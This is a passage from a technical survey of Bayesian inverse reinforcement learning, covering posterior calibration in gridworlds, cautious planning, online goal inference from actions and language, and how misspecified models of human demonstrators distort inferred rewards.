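A posterior is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time. Bajgar and colleagues tested calibration on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds. They drew the reward of each state from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and gave the learner the same Gaussian as its prior. Each learner received five demonstrations of five steps, the transition probabilities, and the demonstrator's $\beta$ of 2. As a reference, they used ValueWalk to draw 5,000 samples from the posterior. They ran a version of AVRIL that also used the transition probabilities, and tuned $\lambda$ on ten other gridworlds to bring AVRIL as close to the reference as possible.

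| Method | Distance to reference posterior | Log-density of true reward | True reward in 90% interval | Expert's action probabilities in 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 | −2.43 | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| QVIRL | 0.486 | −2.44 | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| AVRIL | 1.704 | −7.57 | 52.1% | 72.7% |

The distance is the Wasserstein distance. AVRIL's 90% intervals missed the true reward almost half the time, even with its tuned $\lambda$.

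QVIRL's coverage of 90.1% is weak evidence that it learned from the demonstrations, because a learner that ignored them and returned the prior would also score 90%. The demonstrations visited at most 25 of the 64 states and seem to have revealed little about most individual rewards. By calculation, the prior alone would give the true reward an average log-density of about −2.52, compared with −2.43 for ValueWalk. The distance to the reference is better evidence that QVIRL learned correctly from the data. QVIRL and AVRIL were closer in how well their action predictions matched ValueWalk's, with average differences of 0.207 for QVIRL and 0.250 for AVRIL on a scale from 0 to 1.

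Real applications also lack the correct prior and $\beta$. Bajgar and colleagues varied $\beta$ in a separate test and found that assuming a slightly too erratic demonstrator generally did less harm than assuming one who was too reliable. With very few demonstrations, underestimating $\beta$ even gave the best results. That test measured how much probability the learner put on the best action, so it doesn't show whether the intervals stay calibrated.

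### Using the posterior to be careful

A small grid example shows why the posterior is useful. The learner knows every reward except that of one tile, which lies on a shortcut to the goal. The single demonstration doesn't cross that tile and is consistent with either a good or a bad reward there. If the learner plans with the mean reward, it takes the shortcut, which has a Q-value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for the detour. If it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value drops to 2.7 and the learner takes the detour.

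On the 100 gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues compared policies that maximise the mean return with policies that maximise CVaR, here the average return over the worst 10% of rewards in the posterior. Returns in the table are scaled so that, under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. The last two columns show results for each policy on ValueWalk's samples, where scores can exceed 100 because some sampled rewards yield higher returns than the true one.

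| Policy | True reward | Average over posterior | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

QVIRL's mean policy comes close to ValueWalk's, but its cautious policy gives up 16.8 points of average return and gains only 0.7 in the worst cases, well within the margin of error. ValueWalk's cautious policy gives up 4.4 points and gains 2.2. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less faithfully than its mean. A Gaussian can't match the skewed posteriors of some rewards, and the loss's tendency to keep nearly excluded rewards, as in the corridor, may also contribute.

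In the last row, the policy that is optimal for the true reward scores lower on the worst 10% of the posterior than a random policy scores under the true reward. This happens because the optimal policy crosses states that the demonstrator never visited, where the rewards are good but the learner cannot infer this from the demonstrations.

### From gridworlds to pixels

QVIRL is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw images. On two Atari games, Bajgar and colleagues gave each method 20 demonstrations and measured the game score and the average log-probability of the expert's actions in held-out recordings. IQ-Learn is a strong imitation method that learns a single Q-function.

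| Method | Pong score | Pong log-probability | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL's game scores are within the margin of error of IQ-Learn's, and it predicts the expert's actions much better. But if the log-likelihoods in the table are averages per action, they are still poor. Guessing uniformly among six actions, the usual number in both games, would give −1.79, which is better than every method in the table. In that case, QVIRL must have been confident about many actions that the expert didn't take, especially in *Space Invaders*. Nobody can draw reference samples at this scale, so the gridworld result is the only direct evidence of calibration.

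QVIRL also uses a different loss outside small grids, because it can't compute the KL term over every state. It estimates the term from batches of recorded steps and multiplies it by a weight, which Bajgar and colleagues also call $\lambda$. Bayes' rule fixes the balance between the prior and the data in a gridworld, but in a continuous environment the user sets it by choosing this weight, and a wrong choice can make the posterior too wide or too narrow.

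QVIRL trains its posterior only where it has data. Far from the demonstrations, where uncertainty matters most, the encoder only extrapolates. Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding transitions from other sources, such as trial runs of the learner's current policy. These transitions don't have to come from an expert, because the inverse Bellman equation holds for any action, but they do require a simulator or a larger collection of recordings.

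With such data, the posterior is good enough to choose the next demonstration. In the gridworlds, the learner could request up to 30 short demonstrations, each from the starting state expected to give the most information about the reward. QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests. On the spacecraft-landing task, QVIRL's choices also led to much better policies than random choices did.

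### A prior for one task at a time

QVIRL lacks MandRIL's strength, a prior learned from earlier tasks. In the gridworlds, its prior is fixed. For spacecraft landing and highway driving, QVIRL uses the same demonstrations twice, first to adjust some of the prior's parameters, such as how quickly rewards vary across states, and then to update the prior. Polson and colleagues object to this double use of data. For the Atari games, Bajgar and colleagues hand-designed a kernel that treats two screens as similar if they match in small patches, in motion or in overall layout, and they set its weights separately for each game. For a household robot, someone would have to do similar work for every kind of task.

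In principle, a learner could use QVIRL's loss to estimate how household rewards tend to vary, much as MandRIL's outer loop does. It would minimize the sum of the loss over many tasks that share one set of prior parameters, which would still be empirical Bayes.

### MAVRL: four kinds of feedback

A demonstration leaves most of the environment unexplored, and other kinds of feedback can cover some of the rest. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops in one posterior. Each kind has its own likelihood, and since all of them depend on the same reward, the log-likelihoods simply add up:

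- For a comparison, the probability of preferring trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 is $1/(1+e^{-\beta(R_1-R_2)})$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their returns.
- For a rating, the learner estimates the thresholds in return that separate one star from two, two from three, and so on.
- For a stop, the chance that a supervisor intervenes at any moment is $1-e^{-cL}$, where $L$ is the value lost through recent mistakes and $c$ is the supervisor's strictness. With $cL = 1$, the chance is 63%.
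- Demonstrations use the Boltzmann model.

With all four kinds of feedback, MAVRL's policies reached between 93.5% and 100% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward, across three gridworlds and three control tasks. Part of the gain came from having more feedback. On the gridworld with a cliff, when Baur and colleagues limited the total to 64 pieces of feedback, the return with all four kinds dropped from 100% to 61.9%, about the same as with ratings alone.

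MAVRL keeps AVRIL's single Q-network and its soft Bellman constraint, so it may have the same calibration problem. The answer depends on the kind of feedback. For comparisons and ratings, MAVRL samples rewards from the encoder and adds them up along each trajectory, so the likelihood does test the whole distribution, as the variational bound requires. For demonstrations and stops, the likelihood uses only the Q-network. There the earlier calculation applies again. With a prior variance of 1, an implied reward of 0, and both terms averaged over the same steps, the encoder's best variance is

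$$\sigma^2 = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{\text{TD}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}},$$

where $\lambda_{\text{TD}}$ is the weight of the Bellman constraint and $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ that of the prior. If the first weight is larger than the second, the variance collapses. Baur and colleagues searched for both weights between 0.001 and 2 and picked the values that scored best on a validation measure, such as the return of the resulting policy. A policy trained on the mean reward can earn a high return even if the variances are far too small.

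MAVRL gives each state and action an independent Gaussian, so it can't represent the correlations that comparisons and ratings create between rewards. Suppose two rewards have standard Gaussian priors and someone reports their sum with noise of variance 0.1. The exact posterior variance of each reward is 0.52, since a high value of one can offset a low value of the other. The best approximation without correlations has a variance of 0.09. A rating of a whole trajectory is also a noisy report of a sum of rewards, so MAVRL's intervals are likely to be too narrow even without demonstrations.

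According to the lay summary of *MAVRL*, its uncertainty shows where feedback was scarce or contradictory. The evidence is a set of variance maps, which, like AVRIL's, can show where the learner is more uncertain but not whether that uncertainty is well calibrated. Baur and colleagues also compared MAVRL with an MCMC sampler on the three gridworlds, but only on returns and running time. MAVRL's policies matched or beat the sampler's in about a thirtieth of the time. Since the true rewards of those gridworlds are known, they could also have counted how often the rewards fall inside MAVRL's 90% intervals, separately for each kind of feedback.

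## Inferring a person's goal while they are still acting

In Liu and Zhu's simulated attack, a rescuer at step 40 needed to know which destinations were still plausible. With a short list of candidates, the rescuer could solve one planning problem for each and apply Bayes' rule exactly.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this calculation as an account of how people understand each other's behaviour. A planner works out what someone with a given goal would do. The observer runs the planner for each candidate goal and checks how well it predicts the actions. After seeing action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the observer updates the probability of each goal $g$:

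$$p(g \mid a_{1:t}) \propto p(a_t \mid s_t, g)\; p(g \mid a_{1:t-1}).$$

In their mazes, every step carries a penalty until the figure reaches its goal, and the figure follows the Boltzmann model. Walking past the turning to the kitchen therefore makes the kitchen a less likely goal, because it makes the route there longer.

Baker and colleagues begin with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back. She may be moving erratically towards a single fixed goal, she may have changed her goal, or she may have completed a subgoal, such as posting a letter, on the way to her final one. Each explanation needs a different prior over goals. In three experiments, people watched animated figures in mazes and judged a figure's goal during its movement, judged it afterwards, or predicted what the figure would do next. Baker and colleagues conclude that people's inferences were approximately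 rational, and that people can consider different kinds of goal when making them, as the situation requires.

An observer who allows for a change of mind can recognise a new goal much sooner. Suppose an observer is 99.9% sure that someone is heading for the kitchen and not the bedroom, and the person then turns round. Each step back is four times as probable if the goal is the bedroom as it is if the goal is the kitchen. An observer who assumes a fixed goal needs five such steps before the bedroom becomes the likelier goal. An observer who allows a 5% chance of a switch before each step needs two. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) uses switching goals to track flying and walking robots. Its method also infers how directly the target heads for its goal, and runs about 547 times a second.

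### Plans that fail

Under the Boltzmann model, the person knows the best route but sometimes slips. People also fail because they didn't think far enough ahead. In *Doors, Keys & Gems*, a puzzle where each key opens one door, an agent uses its first key on a door near the blue gem. It needed to collect two other keys first, and now it can't reach the gem. An observer who assumes good planning would take this as evidence that the agent never wanted the blue gem.

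Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, instead model an agent with limited search. It explores a random number of states, about 38 on average with their main settings, then goes to a promising one and plans again from there. It picks the next state to explore with probability

$$P(s) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{c(s) + h(s,g)}{\gamma}\right),$$

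where $c$ is the cost of getting to $s$ and $h$ is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a state whose estimated route is one step longer is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked. The agent's mistakes therefore come mostly from short searches and poor distance estimates, not from random choices.

Sequential inverse plan search (SIPS) uses a particle filter in which each particle is a hypothesis that combines a goal with a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm moves each particle one step along its plan. It searches further only if the plan has run out, so it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance. It then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation given that particle's goal and plan. Once a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the rest.

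Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which does solve for every goal. They also tried a version of Bayesian IRL "with hindsight", which was given the states the recordings would visit and concentrated its computation there, though this information isn't available in real use. The table shows how often the true goal ranked first three quarters of the way through each recording, followed by its average probability at that point.

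| Puzzle | Goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 0.62 | 92%, 0.79 | 86%, 0.81 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74%, 0.61 | 33%, 0.33 | 80%, 0.42 |
| Block Words | 5 | 91%, 0.90 | 56%, 0.21 | 96%, 0.45 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87%, 0.87 | 5%, 0.05 | 100%, 0.53 |

Bayesian IRL did well on Taxi, which has only 125 states, but its planner failed to converge on most of the larger puzzles. It was also slow, averaging 154 seconds per step on *Doors, Keys & Gems* compared with 0.86 for SIPS.

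With hindsight, however, Bayesian IRL ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four puzzles. So SIPS's advantage is in speed and confidence, and I'd be wary of treating the confidence as a strength. In Intrusion Detection, SIPS ranked the true goal first 87% of the time and gave it an average probability of 0.87. That would happen if SIPS gave nearly all the probability to one goal every time, even when that goal was wrong. Bayesian IRL with hindsight was underconfident, since it always ranked the true goal first but gave it a probability of only about 0.53.

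SIPS's probabilities resemble human judgements. In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal in ten recordings, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans. SIPS's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with hindsight. In one recording, the agent turns back to fetch a key it had passed by. People and SIPS then switched from favouring the yellow gem as the goal to favouring the blue one, but Bayesian IRL still favoured yellow, because Boltzmann noise makes undoing an earlier step fairly probable. When five people played the puzzles themselves, SIPS ranked their true goal first 79% of the time in *Doors, Keys & Gems* and 73% in Block Words.

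### Adding what the person says

People who want help often ask for it, though not always clearly. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, which treats an instruction as further evidence about the person's goal. CLIPS assumes that the person plans for both themselves and the assistant, then mentions part of the plan. For each candidate goal, it computes a joint plan and picks out important actions, such as handing over a key. A language model then estimates the probability that someone with those actions in mind would say "Can you pass me the red key?" CLIPS multiplies this by the probability of the person's own actions given that goal.

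The assistant has to leave its own actions out of the calculation. If it had stood still so far and treated that as part of the person's plan, it would infer that the person has a goal that needs no help.

On 30 puzzles with four possible gems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. The average was 0.55 using the instruction alone and 0.31 using actions alone, barely better than the 0.25 from guessing. The average for 100 human raters was 0.67. On 25 household problems, the averages were 0.63 for CLIPS, 0.37 for instructions alone and 0.25 for actions alone. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so combining instructions and actions may help less in ordinary conversation.

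CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the possible goals. In one puzzle, the person asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. It picks the door that leads to both the blue and the green gem, which is safe whichever gem the person wants. But as in the two-box example, averaging assumes that the goal will be known after the next action, so CLIPS assigns no value to finding it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning over future beliefs, which would let an assistant determine when a question is worth asking.

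### Where the candidate goals come from

Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, object that Bayesian goal inference depends on goal spaces specified by hand. They list CLIPS among the newer methods that address this. That seems too generous, because CLIPS uses its language model only to score sentences and still checks every goal on a fixed list.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) extends SIPS to generate its own candidate goals. The task is to guess which word someone is spelling with a tower of lettered blocks, when between 145 and 807 English words would fit. Suppose the person puts "i" on top of "nk". A simple model of letter sequences might complete this as "pink". If the person then puts "t" on top of the "p" block, the "p" is no longer free, which a planner spelling "pink" would hardly ever let happen. The algorithm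 therefore drops "pink", even though it is still a plausible completion of "ink".

Each new guess gets the weight

$$w(g) = \frac{p(g)\,p(a_{1:t} \mid g)}{Q(g)},$$

where $Q(g)$ is the probability of proposing that word. Dividing by $Q$ means that a word gains no credit merely for coming to mind easily. The likelihood covers all the actions so far, so a late guess must also explain the early moves.

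Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the guesses of 100 people with those of each model, using an overlap score that is 1 for identical distributions. The model that kept two hypotheses at a time matched people best, scoring 0.35, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over every word and 0.30 for a two-hypothesis model without the planner. Two halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other. With so few hypotheses, early mistakes can persist. In one scenario, the first few moves misleadingly suggested "atom" and "custom", and both people and the two-hypothesis model held on to those words too long. Models with more hypotheses mostly avoided this.

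*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) infers programs instead of goals. In its method, ROTE, a language model writes short Python programs that could have produced the behaviour, such as one that patrols the walls clockwise. Each program predicts one action at each step. ROTE gives that action a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and divides $\varepsilon$ equally among the others. With six actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a correct prediction has probability 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02, so each wrong prediction lowers a program's probability by a factor of 45 relative to a program that predicted correctly. Sequential Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes particle filters, replaces unlikely programs with new ones. This helped when ROTE had few programs, but made little difference when it started with many.

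Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on scripted agents and people in a gridworld, and on simulated household robots. It was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives, which included imitation and an inverse planner that used a language model. In the gridworld, it predicted people's next actions about as well as other people did. It predicted some repetitive routines better than people did, but people were better at predicting goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Its programs also worked on new grids, though less accurately. But a program that predicts someone's moves may not identify what they want, so an assistant can't rely on it to find a better way for them to reach their goal.

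BALI, from Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, keeps explicit goals and asks about them. It is for shared cooking, where someone might say "I want a quick Italian dinner" and start boiling water. A language model lists plausible dishes, scores each against the person's words and actions, and revises the list after every action. The robot asks a question when

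$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g) > C(t)\,\log n.$$

The left side is the entropy of the robot's belief, and $n$ is the number of dishes on the list. $C(t)$ is the penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls. Since $\log n$ is the largest possible entropy, the rule compares the penalty with the entropy as a share of its maximum. If the robot assigns four dishes probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, that share is 0.68.

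Ghose and colleagues' formula uses the robot's total uncertainty to decide whether to ask a question, and uses expected information only to choose which one. The robot could therefore interrupt when none of its questions would help much, although they describe the rule as asking only when the expected information outweighs the interruption.

In 967 simulated cooking sessions, BALI without questions caused an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps, compared with 13.4 for a method that used only dialogue and 11.8 for one that used only actions. But its top guess about the dish was right only 57.5% of the time, hardly better than the dialogue method's 56.7%. Asking roughly two questions per session raised BALI's accuracy to 75.2% with a small language model and 78.9% with a larger one, so most of the improvement in identifying the dish came from asking questions. The timing results are harder to believe.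 Ghose and colleagues report that, with questions, the last wrong guess came 6% to 7% of the way through a session, which would mean the top guess was right more than 90% of the time.

A language model can also replace the planner. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses one to predict what a partner would do under each candidate goal, then compares the predictions with the partner's actual moves. This avoids solving a separate decision problem for every goal. In a pilot with five people, the robot and its partner finished a building task in fewer steps with this inference than without it.

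### When the true goal is missing

When the list of possible goals is known, updates can be exact and are often fast. Yin and colleagues' tracker needs about two milliseconds per update, while BALI took 12 to 14 seconds per step in its real-world trials. Prior knowledge can also improve accuracy. When Ghose and colleagues gave BALI all 30 recipes and many ways of cooking each, it made no mistakes and its guesses were correct 95% of the time, with 1.2 questions per session.

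An observer can become confident in the wrong goal if the true one isn't on their list, because the probabilities on the list always sum to one. Suppose someone is walking to the pantry, but the observer considers only the kitchen and the bedroom, and thinks them equally likely at first. Each of the person's next ten steps has a probability of 0.9 if the goal is the pantry, 0.6 if it is the kitchen and 0.3 if it is the bedroom. After those steps, the observer is 99.9% sure of the kitchen, and more steps of the same kind would increase this confidence. If the observer had given the pantry even a 1% prior, it would be the most likely goal, at 54%.

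BALI's rule for asking questions wouldn't help here if the pantry stayed off the list of possible goals. The entropy of the observer's beliefs is about 1% of its maximum, so the robot wouldn't ask unless the penalty for interrupting were almost zero. Adding a catch-all goal of "something else" might not help either. If we model the catch-all as random choices among four actions, it gives each step a probability of 0.25, and the kitchen goal still explains the walk far better.

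Generating new goals during the task can solve this problem, but only if the generator eventually proposes the right one. BALI's simulated cooks made pasta, stews, salads, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits, which a language model can easily think of, so those tests don't show what happens when someone has a very unusual goal. The block-stacking study did include some words harder to guess, such as "chump" and "aft".

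The likelihood check suggested for PEMIRL would detect the poor fit in the pantry example, where the ten steps together have a probability of 0.35 if the person is pursuing the true goal but only 0.006 if the goal is the kitchen. Rescaling the posterior hides the poor fit, so the observer would have to record it separately and could treat it as a reason to ask a question.

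## Supervised reward inference and wrong models of the demonstrator

A learner can include the true reward among its candidates but have a wrong model of how people pursue rewards. A false reward may then fit the demonstrations very well, unlike in the pantry example. This is the most serious objection to a posterior over rewards, because every probability in it depends on the demonstrator model.

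Suppose someone likes a distant restaurant better than the café on the corner, but considers only places within sight and so goes to the café. A learner compares two rewards, one that gives the restaurant a Q-value 1 higher than the café's and one that gives the café a Q-value 1 higher than the restaurant's. It assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta = 2$, so each visit to the café multiplies the odds of the second reward by 7.4. After five visits, the learner assigns a probability of 99.995% to the person preferring the café. The likelihood check does not detect the error, because five café visits have a probability of 0.53 under the second reward, higher than that of any other sequence of five choices.

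*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar short-sighted demonstrator in a gridworld, and measures how much a wrong model of the demonstrator harms inference in random environments and a driving task. When the learner had a correct model of the demonstrator's irrationality, some kinds of irrationality made inference harder and others made it easier. Assuming instead that the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational harmed inference far more than any of those differences did.

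### Every reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour can establish if the learner assumes nothing about the demonstrator. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into behaviour. Here are four pairs that all send the person to the café:

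| Planner | Reward for café | Reward for restaurant | Where a helper should take them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Café |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Restaurant |
| Goes to the café whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Picks the highest reward in sight | 1 | 2 | Restaurant |

Flipping the sign of the reward and reversing the planner leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment, so watching the person somewhere else can't rule out the second row, absurd as it sounds. Cao and colleagues' result that two environments can identify a reward doesn't apply, because it assumes a known planner. In general, every reward is compatible with every behaviour, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

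Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual response to results like this, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and a program that picks the lowest reward is hardly longer than one that picks the highest. A realistic account of a person has to specify how strongly each bias operates, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If that takes 1,000 bits beyond the behaviour itself, a prior that halves with every bit favours the empty explanation in the third row by a factor of about $2^{1000}$. The simplicity of the degenerate pairs follows from mild assumptions about the programming language, but the much greater complexity of the realistic pair is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments.

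In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a reward is an average over planners:

$$p(D \mid r) = \sum_{\text{planners}} p(D \mid r, \text{planner})\; p(\text{planner}).$$

It can't be computed until the learner supplies the last factor, a probability distribution over planners. The Boltzmann model puts all the probability on one planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, since no amount of observation can provide them. They also point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so people must share such assumptions. The theorem seems to leave reward inference possible but make the demonstrator model part of the prior, and the data can't correct every error in that model.

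### Which errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors in the demonstrator model still lead to a correct reward after unlimited data. They use two standards of correctness: whether the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

| Assumed demonstrator | Right optimal policies if the real demonstrator… | Right ranking if the real demonstrator… |
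|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Matches the model exactly, including ties | Never |
| Boltzmann-rational | Takes the best actions most often in every state | Is Boltzmann-rational with any $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Maximises causal entropy with any weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann row is fairly encouraging because mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as they are less frequent than the best action and no action has zero probability. The café-goer breaks this condition by usually taking the worse action. A wrong $\beta$ doesn't harm the ranking in the long run, but it distorts a posterior based on a few demonstrations. With $\beta = 4$ instead of 2, each café visit would multiply the odds by 55 instead of 7.4.

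None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose a demonstrator with $\gamma = 0.5$ takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of 3 two steps later, which it discounts to 0.75. A learner that assumes an optimal demonstrator with $\gamma = 0.9$ will conclude that the later reward is at most 1.23. This is a practical problem because, as Skalse and Abate note, researchers tend to choose $\gamma$ somewhat arbitrarily. A wrong discount factor may do no harm in goal inference if the learner knows that only a single transition carries a reward, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

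These results only consider whether a reward has exactly the right optimal policies, not how close it comes. Skalse and Abate expect a slightly wrong $\gamma$ to give a roughly right answer, but they leave the analysis to later work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) studies how large the error is.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the demonstrator can cause an error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible squared distance. Suppose a robot records someone pushing with a force of exactly 0.73. An adversary can construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but who, under one particular reward, is a billion times more likely to use forces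 within a tiny interval around 0.73. The interval is so narrow that overall behaviour barely changes, yet the recorded push is now overwhelming evidence for that reward, which a learner using the original model would miss. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the demonstrator would need a quirk at precisely the recorded actions.

The good news is a bound. Write $w$ for the true reward parameters, $\hat w$ for the learner's maximum-likelihood estimate, and KL for the average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour under the true reward. If the log-probability of every action is concave in the parameters, with curvature of at least $c$, then

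$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat w - w \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\text{KL}.$$

With $c = 1$ and a divergence of 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Concavity roughly means that once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition, even though it sounds natural. If the café-goer goes to the café 88% of the time where the model predicts 12%, the divergence is 1.5, which is too large for the bound to guarantee a small error.

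Hong and colleagues then tested demonstrators who underestimated how often they would slip, discounted the future too heavily, or were still learning the task. The error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the error in the learner's model of the demonstrator. They also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad, and trained a network to imitate them. The reward estimate steadily improved as the learner's model moved from a near-optimal player towards this imitation.

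Each of these tests inferred a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the theory assumes that the data identify the reward uniquely. Hong and colleagues analyse a point estimate, which under a flat prior is the peak of the posterior, so the same error would shift the peak. For Bayesian inference in general, they cite Owhadi and colleagues, who showed in 2015 that two very similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, but also Sprungk, who showed in 2020 that inference is stable under a different measure of similarity.

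### Demonstrators who are teaching

A person who knows that someone is learning from them may depart from efficient behaviour on purpose. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a study first presented in 2016, give the example of a cook who makes sure a beginner sees them wash their hands after touching raw chicken. In their model, a teacher imagines an observer who takes behaviour literally, and picks trajectories that would lead this observer to the right reward:

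$$p_{\text{show}}(\tau \mid r) \propto p_{\text{observe}}(r \mid \tau)^{\alpha}.$$

A higher $\alpha$ means a more deliberate teacher. Suppose that people take either the garden or the corridor, and that 25% of those heading for the kitchen take the garden, compared with 5% of those heading for the bedroom. An observer who initially considers both destinations equally likely would be 83% sure of the kitchen after seeing someone take the garden, and 44% sure after seeing them take the corridor. A teacher with $\alpha = 1$ who wants to convey "kitchen" therefore takes the garden 65% of the time.

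Ho and colleagues had 59 people walk to one of three goals on a small grid. For the two goals that the route could help reveal, people asked to show the goal to a partner took the more informative path in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were only trying to reach it. In a second experiment, stepping on some tile colours lost people points, while other colours were safe. People demonstrating for a partner looped back and forth across several safe colours, while the others took efficient routes.

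Standard IRL algorithms learned better from people who were showing than from people who were simply acting, even though the algorithms assume that the demonstrator is simply acting. This advantage may not always hold, because a learner that takes the loops literally could conclude that the person enjoys orange tiles when they only meant that orange tiles are harmless. But the opposite mistake, assuming that a person is teaching when they are not, seems to be worse. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that when a robot and a person share a payoff, reading the person literally is more robust to error than assuming that they are teaching.

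### Learning from tasks with known rewards

A learner can also estimate how people behave from tasks where their rewards are known. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, train a neural network to reproduce a demonstrator's planning on such tasks. They then freeze the network and adjust the reward for a new task until the network's output matches the demonstrator's behaviour. A second version does not require known rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which is meant to exclude planners that minimise reward.

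Shah and colleagues found that learning the demonstrator's planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but replacing an exact planner with a neural approximation reduced performance far more than learning the planner improved it. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, learners need an approach between relying purely on data and relying on hand-built models of known biases.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, later revised, leave out the planner altogether. Their method, SRI, trains a network to go straight from behaviour to reward. Each training task has some recordings of behaviour and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards. An encoder $f$ turns the recordings into a short list of numbers, and a second network $g$ combines that list with a state to predict the state's reward. Training minimises the squared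 error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(g\big(s, f(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N)\big) - r(s)\Big)^2\right].$$

Inferring the reward on a new task takes no planning or gradient steps, though a robot still has to learn a policy for that reward. The recordings don't have to show anyone attempting the task. A recording of someone pointing at a cup is enough, if people in the training tasks also pointed at what they wanted.

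KD-BIRL uses similar data to compute a posterior, but SRI produces a single reward function. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of training tasks grows, this function converges to the posterior mean reward and policies optimised for it approach the highest expected return under the posterior. The proof uses the fact that planning for the mean reward is optimal. If the estimate is within $\delta$ of the posterior mean everywhere, the resulting policy loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected return, which is 0.2 when $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

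The theorem has several conditions:

- States and actions lie in bounded, closed spaces, returns are bounded, and rewards vary continuously.
- The family of networks is well behaved (compact parameters and equicontinuous functions) and includes one that computes the posterior mean.
- Training finds the global minimum of the loss.
- The labelled states cover the whole environment.
- The new task's reward and behaviour come from the same distribution as those in training.

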